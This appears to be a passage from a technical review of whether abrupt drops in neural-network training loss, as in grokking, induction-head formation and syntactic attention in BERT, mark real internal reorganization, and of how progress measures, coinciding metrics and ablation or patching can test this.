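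Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied a case with several thresholds in a row. The next token depended on three groups of earlier positions, of decreasing importance. All three heads of their transformer first attended to the most important group. Later one head moved to the second group, and then another moved to the third, while the remaining heads adjusted to compensate. The loss plateaued at each stage. Smaller random initial weights slowed the whole process, and heads that began exactly identical learned only the most important pattern, because nothing could make them differ.

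The plateau can differ in detail from the one in the two-weight example, which affects how to look for hidden progress. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next state in random sequences where each state depended only on the one before it. The networks first predicted from how often each state occurred. Later they formed an induction head, and the loss dropped abruptly. In a version of the network with eight adjustable numbers and learned position scores, only two of the numbers matter near the plateau, one for attending to the previous state (δ) and one for matching (β).

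A rough calculation gives a saddle at β = δ = 0, with the loss falling as the product βδ grows. This doesn't explain why the network reliably moves to positive values of both, since negative values of both would lower the loss equally at first. Gibson and colleagues found that weak correlations in the data tilt the saddle. For example, a sequence is slightly more likely than chance to return to its state from two steps earlier. Under this constant tilt, β and δ grow in proportion to time. When they scrambled the second-to-last state, which removes that correlation, δ grew with the square of time instead, as they had predicted. Once both numbers are large enough, the network reaches what they call a cliff, which they attribute to the softmax (the step that turns attention scores into proportions).

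A small calculation suggests that the softmax alone produces a noticeable bend but hardly a cliff. Suppose one position competes for attention with 255 others and its score rises from zero at a constant speed. Its share of attention reaches 10 per cent at a score of 3.3 and 90 per cent at 7.7, an abruptness ratio of 1.3. The steeper drop must therefore also involve β and δ speeding up once their growth begins to reduce the loss. The theory predicted that the wait would grow as N/log N with sequence length N, and this held in simulations with plain gradient descent. More elaborate optimizers and position encodings introduce effects the theory does not cover.

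In the same networks, an internal threshold can determine which mechanism forms. When the training data came from fewer than about 94 distinct random processes, the networks memorized the processes and formed no induction head. Near that number, networks from some random starts formed an induction head early in training, while those from others formed none within 50,000 iterations, with few cases in between. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between the two circuits. The circuit that predicts better early on gets more weight in the output, which also gives it more of the training signal and leaves less for the other. Slowing the induction circuit's learning, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the number of processes needed for an induction head to form.

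None of these accounts requires an unusual event in the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples had most influence on induction heads in a language model and found them spread evenly over the run, although the measured strength of the heads jumped. Examples from early, middle and late parts of the run all promoted the heads when moved into the window where the heads formed, and the heads kept developing even with 95 per cent of the examples in that window masked. The paper calls this "steady accumulation". It is good evidence against a sudden cause, but the effect can still be sudden. In the two-weight example, the product jumps even though the data never change.

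### Two readings of one curve

On one reading, these cases are real reorganizations because training accelerates. In the two-weight example, each weight moves about 38 times as fast at its quickest as at the start, regardless of the scoring rule. This reading uses "phase transition" to mean a fast change. Fast change alone does not establish a new mechanism, since the output is the product of a and b at both the start and the end of training.

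The network of Singh and colleagues also meets the new-mechanism definition, because it was guessing before the jump. On the plateau it guessed between two labels without matching the characters, and was right half the time. After the jump, nearly all of its correct answers depended on matching the characters.

The same cases can also be read as gradual progress, because some quantity rose smoothly throughout. For the two weights, that quantity is the logarithm of s. On this reading, the change was not fast, and a mechanism that contributes 0.01 per cent of an answer is already the one that later contributes 90 per cent. This reading is a weak objection to the claim of a new mechanism in a case like Singh's, where the faint circuit existed but the network's correct answers came from somewhere else.

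A suitable rescaling of the axis turns any rising curve into a straight line. The logarithm of s is better justified than most rescalings because it allows a forecast. For the two-weight product, a line drawn through the logarithm at times 1 and 2 correctly predicts that the product will pass 0.1 at about 3.5. With three weights, extending the line from the initial growth rate predicts a wait of about 50 units, but the true wait is 19.5, because 1/a changes at a steady rate and the logarithm does not. Identifying which quantity should be smooth requires knowing how the parts interact.

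Singh and colleagues' results are often summarized as smooth parts producing a sharp whole, which is accurate only for parts that learned alone. They also examined saved checkpoints of ordinary training, where nothing had been clamped, by supplying perfect versions of the other parts at each checkpoint and measuring the loss. By this measure, copying improved abruptly too. The clamping experiments therefore show that the interaction causes the acceleration, but they don't prove that copying was improving steadily and undetected in the run that jumped. The two kinds of run also differ only by degree. When Singh and colleagues clamped a head to weaker and weaker versions of the correct attention pattern, the loss curve changed gradually from a smooth exponential to the usual plateau and drop.

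Neither reading relies on the physicist's sense of "phase transition". Starting with smaller weights makes the jump look sharper relative to the wait before it, but only because the wait is longer, and the initial size of the weights is not the size of the system. Work closer to the physicist's sense varies a quantity other than training time. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) repeatedly trained a digit classifier until it stopped improving, raising the penalty on large weights each time. The error of the finished networks jumped at five values of the penalty, and at each one the networks lost the ability to recognize particular digits. These jumps also involve a saddle point, which separates two solutions that trade places as the better one. But like the GPT-3 jumps, they are differences between finished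 networks, not between checkpoints of one run.

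## Measures that move before the jump

The clamping experiments left open whether anything improves in an ordinary training run while the loss stays flat. Answering this requires a progress measure, computed from the network's internals at each checkpoint. Nanda, Chan and colleagues built the best-known ones in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They worked out how a small network does addition, then looked for traces of that method at earlier checkpoints.

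### Adding numbers on a circle

A one-layer transformer learned to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and used all of these training pairs at every step, so one epoch (a pass through the training data) was one step. Training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The network soon got every training pair right, but did well on unseen pairs only after about 10,000 epochs.

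The network's learned method resembles turning a dial with 113 marks. Adding 50 and 80 means turning the dial 50 marks (159.3 degrees) and then another 80 (254.9 degrees), which leaves it at 54.2 degrees. This is mark 17, which matches 130 − 113 = 17. The network stores each number as the sine and cosine of its angle, and combines the angles with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for sines. Each candidate answer c then gets an output score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the numbers being added and w sets how far the dial turns per unit. The score is highest when c is the right answer.

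A single dial would score some wrong answers almost as high as the right one, so the network uses five, which turn by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks per unit. Nanda and colleagues call these numbers the key frequencies. On the dial that turns 14 marks per unit, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 on the dial that turns 35 marks per unit, so adding the two scores rules it out.

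Ablation confirmed that the network depends on this method. Removing any one key frequency from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent. In four more networks with different random starts, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to 6.5 or higher, compared with 4.7 for guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

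### Two losses and three phases

Nanda and colleagues applied the same ablations to checkpoints from earlier in training to get two progress measures. The restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the output scores except a constant and the key frequencies, and it is low if the dial method alone could do the task. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. It stays low while the network gets the training answers in some other way, and it rises as those answers come to depend on the dial method.

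| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls | Not part of the definition |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises | Falls smoothly |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops sharply |

The dial method therefore formed over about 8,000 epochs in which neither the training loss nor the test loss moved much. This is why Nanda and colleagues concluded that grokking is gradual amplification followed by the removal of memorizing components, not a sudden shift. A new mechanism can still form gradually, and the rise in excluded loss is good evidence that one did. By epoch 9,400, the network's answers on the training pairs depended on frequencies that they did not depend on at epoch 1,400.

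Cleanup is still fast. While the memorizing parts remain, they add noise to the output scores on unseen pairs and hide the dial method. Once the dials fit the training pairs, the memorizing parts are no longer needed, and weight decay removes them. The weights also concentrate on a few frequencies much more quickly during cleanup than before. If the phase boundaries mark the start and end of each change, cleanup has an abruptness ratio of about 0.5, compared with 5.7 for circuit formation. The test loss also jumps, even though it gives partial credit, so rescoring does not remove the jump.

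Cleanup can't be the only cause of sudden drops in loss, though. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs, the network generalized without the delay, yet training and test loss still fell sharply together. Loss also dropped sharply when they trained networks to add five-digit numbers and to predict repeated sequences, with fresh examples at every step, although such networks have almost nothing memorized to clear away. In an appendix, they describe grokking as a combination of limited data, a penalty that favours simple solutions, and a "phase transition" in learning the general method. They speculate that the phase transition reflects a threshold beyond which progress becomes rapid. That leaves more room for a sudden change inside the network than their main conclusion suggests.

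### Hidden progress on parities

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a task that involves no memorization, because every batch contains new examples. The input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to discover which k matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. Finding two of the three relevant values doesn't help predict the label, because their product matches it only when the third is +1, which happens half the time. Many kinds of network learned the task, and in almost all of them the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell rapidly.

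A network could produce this curve by wandering at random until it hit on the right set, but two observations are evidence against that. First, random search is most likely to succeed at the very start, yet none of the million runs in one histogram finished unusually early. Second, when training was restarted from the same initial weights with different examples, the jump came at about the same time, so the starting weights largely determine when it happens.

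Their theory explains where the progress comes from. In a small example, one neuron has five inputs, two of which determine the label. It outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, and every weight starts at 1. Under the simple loss that Barak and colleagues use for this example, the average first step raises each relevant weight by 0.19 times the learning rate and lowers each irrelevant weight by 0.06 times the learning rate. The weights already distinguish the relevant inputs, although the network's answers are no better than chance. The difference between the two weight changes shrinks as the problem grows. With 4 relevant inputs out of 31, it takes roughly 30,000 examples to detect the difference above the sampling noise, ignoring constants and logarithms.

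In an idealized network that multiplies k weighted sums together, the relevant weights then speed up one another's growth, like the weights in the three-weight product. Barak and colleagues proved that for k of 3 or more and large n, the error stays at 49 per cent or above for almost all of the training time. According to their formulas, with 3 relevant inputs among 300 and all weights starting equal, the relevant weights grow about 3.5-fold while the error falls from 50 to 49 per cent, which takes about 70 per cent of the training time.

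For ordinary networks, one measure is the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. It was chosen because the change in the weights approximates the initial gradient, in which the relevant inputs stand out. It showed gradual movement during the plateau and behaved differently when the network trained on noise. The noise comparison is important because weights move in any training run.

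The plateau depends on the network as well as the task. In wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the power k, the error fell roughly linearly from the start.

### Attention during a plateau

Both of these measures came from tasks whose solution has a simple mathematical description. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studies what a transformer does while its loss is stuck, across a range of simple tasks. In the main task, the network receives 16 numbers and must output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. A one-layer transformer with a single attention head can do this perfectly.

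On the plateau, the network had already learned the easy part, copying the first number, but it mostly repeated itself in the rest of its output. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80 per cent of its output tokens were the same as the next one. Its internal vectors at different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical directions). Repetition in the training data can't fully explain this, because the network still used only a few distinct tokens on a task where neighbouring answers are never equal.

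Their progress measure is the share of total attention, ignoring signs, that goes to the positions needed for each answer:

progress = (attention on the needed positions) / (attention on all positions).

The measure rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. Between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely fell, it climbed noticeably and the repetition declined.

Multiplying the attention on the needed positions by 10 from the first step made the network learn sooner, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made it learn much later. This head uses linear attention, whose proportions need not add up to one, so a factor of 10 also strengthens the signal as a whole, which may explain some of the speed-up. In a cleaner experiment, the plateau disappeared when the embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for the input tokens) and the attention weights were frozen at their final values and everything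 else was retrained from scratch. Freezing the final perceptron, or the final embeddings and output layer, left the plateau in place. Slow learning of attention was therefore the bottleneck, which agrees with what Singh and colleagues found by clamping.

Gopalani and Hu also looked for these symptoms in language models. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights, the similarity between positions rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, it fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These results show that large models pass through a similar degenerate state early in training. They don't show hidden progress towards any particular ability, because the attention measure needs a task whose relevant positions are known. Barez and colleagues cite a closer parallel, in which attention circuits for recalling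 facts formed during a plateau and performance then improved rapidly.

### Measures chosen after the fact

Anyone who has a network's final weights can construct a progress measure for any jump. One such measure is the percentage by which training has reduced the initial distance to those weights. It must end at 100 per cent, and it will usually start rising long before the score does, whether the network is learning to add or memorizing noise. If the curve still bends too sharply, rescaling the axis will straighten it, as it would any rising curve. A network also contains millions of numbers, and some of them will rise smoothly through the plateau by chance.

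*Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a number computed from the weights and the step count is a progress measure if some yes-or-no rule applied to it tells whether the jump has happened. This definition is too loose to help, because the step count itself satisfies it. For a jump at step 10,000, the rule is whether the count has reached 10,000.

Earlier definitions of a progress measure were stricter. Barak and colleagues required that it predict the time to successful training, and Nanda and colleagues required that it precede the jump and be causally linked to it. A measure should meet both requirements to count as evidence, because a successful forecast is harder to get by luck than a smooth curve, and a causal link shows that the measure tracks the mechanism behind the jump. Researchers should also fix the measure in advance, including its scale and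 the components it covers, so that they can't choose whichever version works best after seeing the results.

| Study | Fixed in advance? | Causal link? | Predicts when the jump comes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Partly: the method came from one network and carried over to others, but each finished network supplied its own key frequencies | Yes, in finished networks, by ablation | No |
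| Barak and colleagues | Yes, from theory, though the proofs cover simplified networks | Partial: a comparison with noise, but no direct intervention on the measure | Not shown, although the starting weights largely set the time |
| Gopalani and Hu | Largely: the task determines the needed positions | Yes, by changing attention during training | Only the direction of the change |

Nanda and colleagues partly answer the objection about hindsight. A key frequency is one that survived, so their measures would miss a frequency that grew for a while and then faded. But in a footnote they describe a version that computes the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and takes the highest, and they report broadly similar curves. This version still assumes that the network will use frequencies, but it doesn't assume which ones. They also report a useful negative case, in which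 a network trained without weight decay never generalized and its excluded loss didn't rise.

Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. All five of their main runs had finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but cleanup began at different times. One check would be to measure the excluded loss at, say, epoch 4,000 and see whether ranking the runs by it gives the order in which they later jump.

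According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of new behaviour is retrospective: researchers study the finished mechanism, then apply a measure to checkpoints saved earlier in training. They do mention one account of grokking that made successful predictions. Varma and others explained grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit that needs smaller weights to produce the same output. From this they predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalize if training continued on too little data, and that some networks would generalize late but only partly. Both effects appeared. This supports the idea of competing circuits, but the predictions cover what happens when the data change, not when the jump will happen.

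### The three phases since 2025

Recent work on grokking mostly adds to the three-phase account. Gu and colleagues argue that weight decay spreads the embeddings of the input numbers evenly, but that generalization also requires the training pairs to lie close enough to the unseen ones, so cleanup alone cannot produce it. By choosing the training pairs deliberately, a researcher can cap the accuracy that the network will ever reach.

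They also propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, and report that it changes almost identically to the test loss. This makes it convenient for monitoring but poor evidence of hidden progress, which requires a quantity that changes while the test loss does not. The distance also shrinks whenever all the embeddings shrink, which weight decay tends to cause.

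*Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) more directly challenges the idea of gradual progress. It reports on a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97 and concludes that generalization "is not acquired incrementally" but appears through an internal phase transition. During the jump, the embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies, and an estimate of the weights' compressibility changed sharply over the same period.

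Their evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. They describe an analysis at four checkpoints, at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and place the transition between 1,000 and 10,000. With no checkpoints in the 9,000 steps between, the analysis can't distinguish a slow change from a fast one. Nanda and colleagues also saw concentration on a few frequencies speed up during cleanup, after the dial method had already formed, so a sharp rise in concentration is weak evidence of how the method arose. Measuring the excluded loss every few hundred steps between 1,000 and 10,000 would show whether the deeper network built its method gradually before the jump.

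## Several continuous measures that jump together

A progress measure follows one quantity through the plateau before a jump. Researchers who want to show that a jump is real often gather several quantities that change at the jump itself. Their argument has four steps:

- A thresholded readout produces a jump through a scoring rule, such as exact match.
- A continuous measure gives credit for partial improvement, so it has no cutoff that could make steady progress look sudden.
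- Independent measures follow different rules, and no single rule can make them all bend at the same training step.
- If several of them do bend at the same step, the network itself must have changed abruptly there.

When several continuous measures jump at the same checkpoint, that is strong evidence against coincidence, especially if there are many checkpoints. If three unrelated measures could each jump at any of 30 checkpoints with equal probability, all three would jump at the same one once in 900 cases. With five checkpoints, they would do so once in 25. But measures with different scoring rules may still not be independent, because they can all depend on the same quantity inside the network.

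### One smooth variable behind three jumps

Suppose a network must choose between "bark" and "barks", and one attention head finds the subject. The head gives the subject a score of s and each of 1,000 other words a score of 0, so the subject's share of attention is e^s/(e^s + 1000). The head adds 12 times this share to the output score of the right verb form. Before this addition, the wrong form's score is 6 points higher. Throughout training, s rises by 1 every 1,000 steps.

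| Training step | Hidden score s | Attention on the subject | Probability of the right form | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 5.9 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 5.4 |
| 6,000 | 6 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 2.6 |
| 7,000 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 8,000 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

All three measures are continuous, and all change mostly between steps 5,000 and 8,000. One comes from the attention pattern and two from the outputs. Yet the same head did the same job from the start, and its score rose at a constant rate. The steepness comes from the softmax, which is part of the network, and not from a benchmark. The change was fast in one sense, because the attention share changed quickly, but it involved no new mechanism.

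A shared cause can also produce a misleading order of events. Attention on the subject passes one half at about step 6,900, and with these numbers so does the probability of the right form. If the wrong form started 9 points ahead, the probability would pass one half at step 8,000, and grammar would seem to follow attention. If the wrong form started only 3 points ahead, the probability would pass one half at step 5,800, before attention did.

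The number of measures therefore matters less than it seems. Suppose a bend in one measure triples the odds in favour of reorganization. Bends in three independent measures would multiply the odds by 27, but if all three measures are readings of the same hidden variable, the odds would only triple.

Real networks have shared causes like this. By intervening on attention alone, Gopalani and Hu changed the severity of two seemingly separate symptoms they had observed during loss plateaus, repetition and near-parallel internal vectors. Jithendrakumar (2026), in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, gives an example across runs. He trained image classifiers of three depths and counted a "phase transition" whenever the separation between image classes inside the network changed by more than 5 per cent of its starting value. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark,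 the correlation between the number of transitions and test accuracy was −0.84 across all depths but 0.04 among networks of the same depth. Depth had been driving both, with the deepest networks making the most transitions and scoring worst.

A reorganization is also a shared cause, because a new circuit should change a network's attention, outputs and loss together. Coincident jumps are therefore good evidence of a shared cause, but they don't show whether that cause changed suddenly or grew at a steady rate.

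### Syntactic attention in BERT

The best-known evidence that several measures jump together in a realistic language model comes from BERT. Chen and colleagues trained three BERT models from different random starts for 300,000 steps and studied attention heads that link words according to grammar. In a standard grammatical analysis, nearly every word has a parent, the word it modifies. In "ugly nests", for example, the parent of "ugly" is "nests".

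To measure this, they found, for each word and each attention head, the other word with the largest attention weight to or from it, and checked whether that word was its parent. For each kind of grammatical link, such as adjective to noun, they kept the head that did best. The share of words matched with the right parent is the unlabeled attachment score, or UAS. They measured grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, with only one acceptable sentence in each pair. A model scores a point if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, for example "These patients do respect themselves" over the same sentence with "himself".

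They dated each jump with the formula described earlier, which picks the step where a measure's gain over the next Δ steps most exceeds its gain over the previous Δ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that UAS is 0.10 at step 15,000, 0.12 at step 20,000 and 0.45 at step 25,000. With Δ = 5,000, the difference at step 20,000 is 0.33 − 0.02 = 0.31, and the formula picks that step as the break if no other step has a larger difference.

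In all three runs the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. UAS jumped at the start of this fall and then levelled off, while the loss kept falling and BLiMP accuracy jumped later. Scores on a set of language-understanding tasks, measured after further training on each task, rose abruptly along with UAS. The estimated number of independent directions in which the network's internal vectors vary fell for most of training, but rose between the UAS jump and the BLiMP jump. This reversal is harder, though not impossible, to explain by one smoothly rising variable.

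Chen and colleagues also tested whether the scoring created the breaks. They replaced UAS with the attention weight on the correct word, and BLiMP accuracy with the probability of the correct sentence as a share of the two sentences' combined probability. Both curves still jumped, which answers the objection that accuracy flips when one option overtakes another. The shared-cause objection remains, because these are almost the same measures as in the imaginary verb example, where a steadily rising score made both jump. Plotting the attention scores before the softmax would be a more direct test, because it would remove any steepness the softmax adds.

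### Could the optimizer have taken longer steps?

The curves are also all plotted against training steps. If the optimizer began moving the weights further at each step, 10,000 steps' worth of gradual learning could fit into 2,000, and every measure would seem to jump at once. The learning rate probably didn't cause the jump in the BERT runs, because it rose over the first 10,000 steps and then declined steadily, and the jump came well after the decline began. But other factors also affect how far the weights move at each step.

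The breaks remained in the earlier plot against the size of the weights. Chen and colleagues also found them when they plotted the curves against the distance from the initial weights and against the total length of the path travelled. They estimated the path length by adding up straight lines between saved checkpoints, which underestimates the length of a winding path. All these axes cover the whole network, so they could miss a speed-up confined to a few heads, but such a speed-up would be a change inside the network and not an artefact of the axis.

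Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, varied dataset size instead of training time. They trained small BERT models separately on datasets of different sizes, with five runs, and evaluated each model at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. UAS again rose sharply over a particular range of dataset sizes, and the loss curves changed abruptly with it. A burst of long steps in the middle of one run can't explain a jump between separately trained models. Like the GPT-3 results, though, this experiment compares finished networks. It suggests that the amount of data determines whether a model benefits from forming syntactic heads, but provides little evidence about how quickly they form in any one run.

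### Agreement over time but not between runs

UAS and BLiMP both improve as training goes on, so some agreement between their curves is unsurprising. Comparing many models at the same point in training removes that common trend. Chen and colleagues did this with MultiBERTs, a public collection of 25 BERT models that differ only in their random starts. Models with higher UAS had neither lower loss nor better BLiMP accuracy. (The R² values in the paper are −2,821 for loss and −317 for BLiMP. An ordinary fitted line can't give an R² below zero on its own data, so the scatter of the runs is better evidence than these figures.)

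This weakens the idea that more syntactic attention always means better grammar. The two may still be related, because all the finished models had long since acquired syntactic attention, and grammar may need only a certain amount of it. Chen and colleagues suggest this too, because when they encouraged syntactic attention, BLiMP accuracy rose sharply before UAS had levelled off. A better test would be to check whether BLiMP jumped earlier in the runs where UAS jumped earlier. The MultiBERTs checkpoints are too far apart for that. Only five of the models have intermediate checkpoints, and in those both UAS and BLiMP rose within the first 20,000 steps.

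### Suppressing and promoting syntactic attention

Chen and colleagues then intervened in training. They added an extra term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words).

For each linked pair, the term takes the largest attention weight from any head in each direction. A positive λ penalizes this attention and a negative λ rewards it. An automatic parser supplied the grammatical links for the training text. The table shows averages over three runs for each kind of training. Random guessing would score 0.50 on BLiMP.

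| Syntactic attention | Loss at step 100,000 | BLiMP at step 100,000 | BLiMP at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither UAS nor BLiMP showed a clear break, and grammatical ability stayed worse. This is evidence that syntactic attention contributes to grammatical ability. If the two merely appeared at the same time, removing syntactic attention should have left the BLiMP break in place.

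The penalty probably did not harm grammar just by making the model worse at everything. The rewarded models had even higher loss than the penalized ones, yet their BLiMP accuracy matched that of ordinary training. But the penalty discourages any attention between linked words, whatever its purpose, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the real cause may be something closely associated with syntactic attention. Their penalized models also stayed above chance on BLiMP, so some grammatical knowledge doesn't need syntactic attention.

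In the timing experiments, lifting the penalty after about 3,000 steps made UAS jump earlier and further than in ordinary training. Longer penalties delayed and weakened the jump. Whenever the UAS jump occurred, the BLiMP break came after it. This consistent order is much better evidence that the break depends on the jump than a single coincidence in ordinary training.

The penalized models also had a break, a drop in loss at around step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy based on more distant context. If they lifted the penalty after that break, UAS never spiked. Lifting it in the middle of the break gave the worst models. The loss of the ordinary models therefore doesn't show that two ways of predicting words compete during training. The benefit of a brief penalty disappeared with longer training, and by step 300,000 the loss was the same as in ordinary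 training.

The interventions show that grammar depends on something like syntactic attention, which supports a new mechanism, but they don't show how abruptly that attention forms. A penalty that stopped the head from growing would also prevent grammar if the head normally grew at a constant rate, as in the verb example, so the case for a fast change still depends on the curves.

### Five measures of one text

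*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* makes a stronger claim about a much smaller model, but with weaker evidence. A transformer with 3.6 million weights learned to predict Tiny Shakespeare, a text of about 1.1 million characters, one character at a time. The researchers trained it from five random starts. At each checkpoint, they used it to generate 30,000 characters, split the output into words, and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

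Several statistics changed at around steps 230 to 250. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked and then collapsed, while the number of different correct ones grew faster. The researchers also counted the correct and incorrect words in 21-word windows of the text and calculated the dispersion of each count, which is its variance divided by its mean. Random, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, which has a dispersion of 1. During training, the dispersion fell from about 1 to well below 1 for correct words and did the reverse for incorrect words. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the counts are from a Poisson distribution, rose for correct words and fell towards zero for incorrect ones.

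The paper treats these as independent measures whose agreement rules out a metric artefact. But every word in a window is either correct or incorrect, so the two counts always add up to 21 and must have the same variance. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, regardless of its neighbours. The mean number of correct words is then 21q and the variance is 21q(1 − q), which gives a dispersion of 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. The KL divergence depends only on q as well:

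| Share of correct words (q) | Dispersion, correct | Dispersion, incorrect | KL divergence, correct | KL divergence, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.003 |

The whole reversal follows from a rising share of correct words. The paper interprets the low dispersion as a sign of regular, structured word use, but here the words have no structure. The counts vary little because a window of 21 words can't contain more than 21 correct ones.

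The share of correct words is also a thresholded readout. A word counts only if all of its characters fit together, so small gains compound as they do in exact match on long answers. If the chance of getting each character right rises from 0.6 to 0.9, four-letter words come out right about five times as often, but one-letter words only 1.5 times as often. Longer words therefore benefit most, which would also raise the average length of correct words. By default the model output its most probable character, which adds another cutoff. The researchers found smooth loss curves alongside jumps in word statistics, as thresholded readout predicts.

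The dispersion for correct words briefly moved back towards 1 at around the same time as the other changes, which doesn't fit a steadily rising q. The researchers interpret this and the peak in incorrect words as the crossing of a barrier between two states. A temporary increase in errors would produce both effects, so they may reflect a real irregularity in training, but they count as one observation. The pattern recurred across five random starts, though the same arithmetic is built into each run. The researchers say that the link between their statistics and changes inside the network remains open.

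### What a convincing version needs

Researchers can avoid such links by measuring different objects, such as the weights, the attention patterns and the outputs. Arithmetic can't force these measures to agree, as it did with the word counts. They could still jump together because they all depend on something that grows smoothly, so at least one measure should be as close as possible to the quantity that might be growing steadily, such as an attention score before the softmax.

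It also helps to pair each ability with its own internal measure. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracks, for several grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, the attention from the word that must take the right form to the earlier word that determines its form. Around when accuracy improved, the largest changes were in a few heads, and the strongest heads differed between phenomena. A researcher could test whether each phenomenon's accuracy jumps closest in time to the change in its own heads. If one variable drove the whole network, there would be no reason to expect this match.

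The internal measure must also reflect whether the network has learned the useful pattern. In a simplified mathematical model of attention, Catteau and colleagues show that two heads can diverge by fitting random quirks of the training data, and learn the useful pattern only once they have more data. A measure of how much the heads differ would jump before they learn it.

Several random starts are necessary for a similar reason. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that the set of three attention heads most important for grammatical agreement in a Pythia model with 410 million weights differed in every run. Researchers should therefore set a rule in advance for choosing heads instead of listing specific heads.

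Closely spaced checkpoints are needed to tell whether measures jump at the same time. In the BERT study, the ordinary model improved at predicting words from short and long contexts at the same time, while the penalized model improved at one context length after another. Chen and colleagues point out that the ordinary model changed later in training, when they saved fewer checkpoints, so its improvements may only appear simultaneous because of the gaps between checkpoints. Evidence that one measure leads another requires a lead that spans several checkpoints.

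Researchers should also state the expected order of onsets and the rule for dating them before looking at the curves. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, dated jumps in GPT-2 and Pythia models by the first checkpoint at which a measure passed a set level, because they found the formula of Chen and colleagues too sensitive to small fluctuations. They too report that UAS rises before BLiMP accuracy improves, which extends the order found in BERT to models that predict the next word. But with a fixed level, the order of onsets can depend on the level chosen. In the verb example, attention passes 0.25 at step 5,800 and 0.75 at step 8,000, while the probability of the right form passes one half in between.

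Failing to find measures that jump together is weaker evidence against internal reorganization than finding them is for it, because a new mechanism can form gradually, as the dial method for modular addition did. Measures of that mechanism then need not change sharply at the jump.

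## Ablating and patching mechanisms before and after the jump

Penalizing syntactic attention in BERT showed that the model's grammatical ability depended on it, but the penalty affected training as a whole. Researchers can test whether a network computes its answers differently after a jump by using the last checkpoint before the jump and the first one after it. They remove parts from each checkpoint, or swap parts between the two, and see which answers change.

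### Removing parts and swapping them

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that does not depend on the current input. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input.

Patching replaces an internal value with the value from another run. The two runs usually use the same network on inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". If copying one attention head's output from the second run into the first changes the network's prediction from "is" to "are", that head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

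Patching between checkpoints uses one input and two networks. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this design from the usual one and uses it to find where information takes effect, which may not be where it arises. A head's attention pattern depends on what the earlier layers of its own network have computed, so copying the pattern also transfers the benefit of any improvement in those layers, while copying the head's weights does not.

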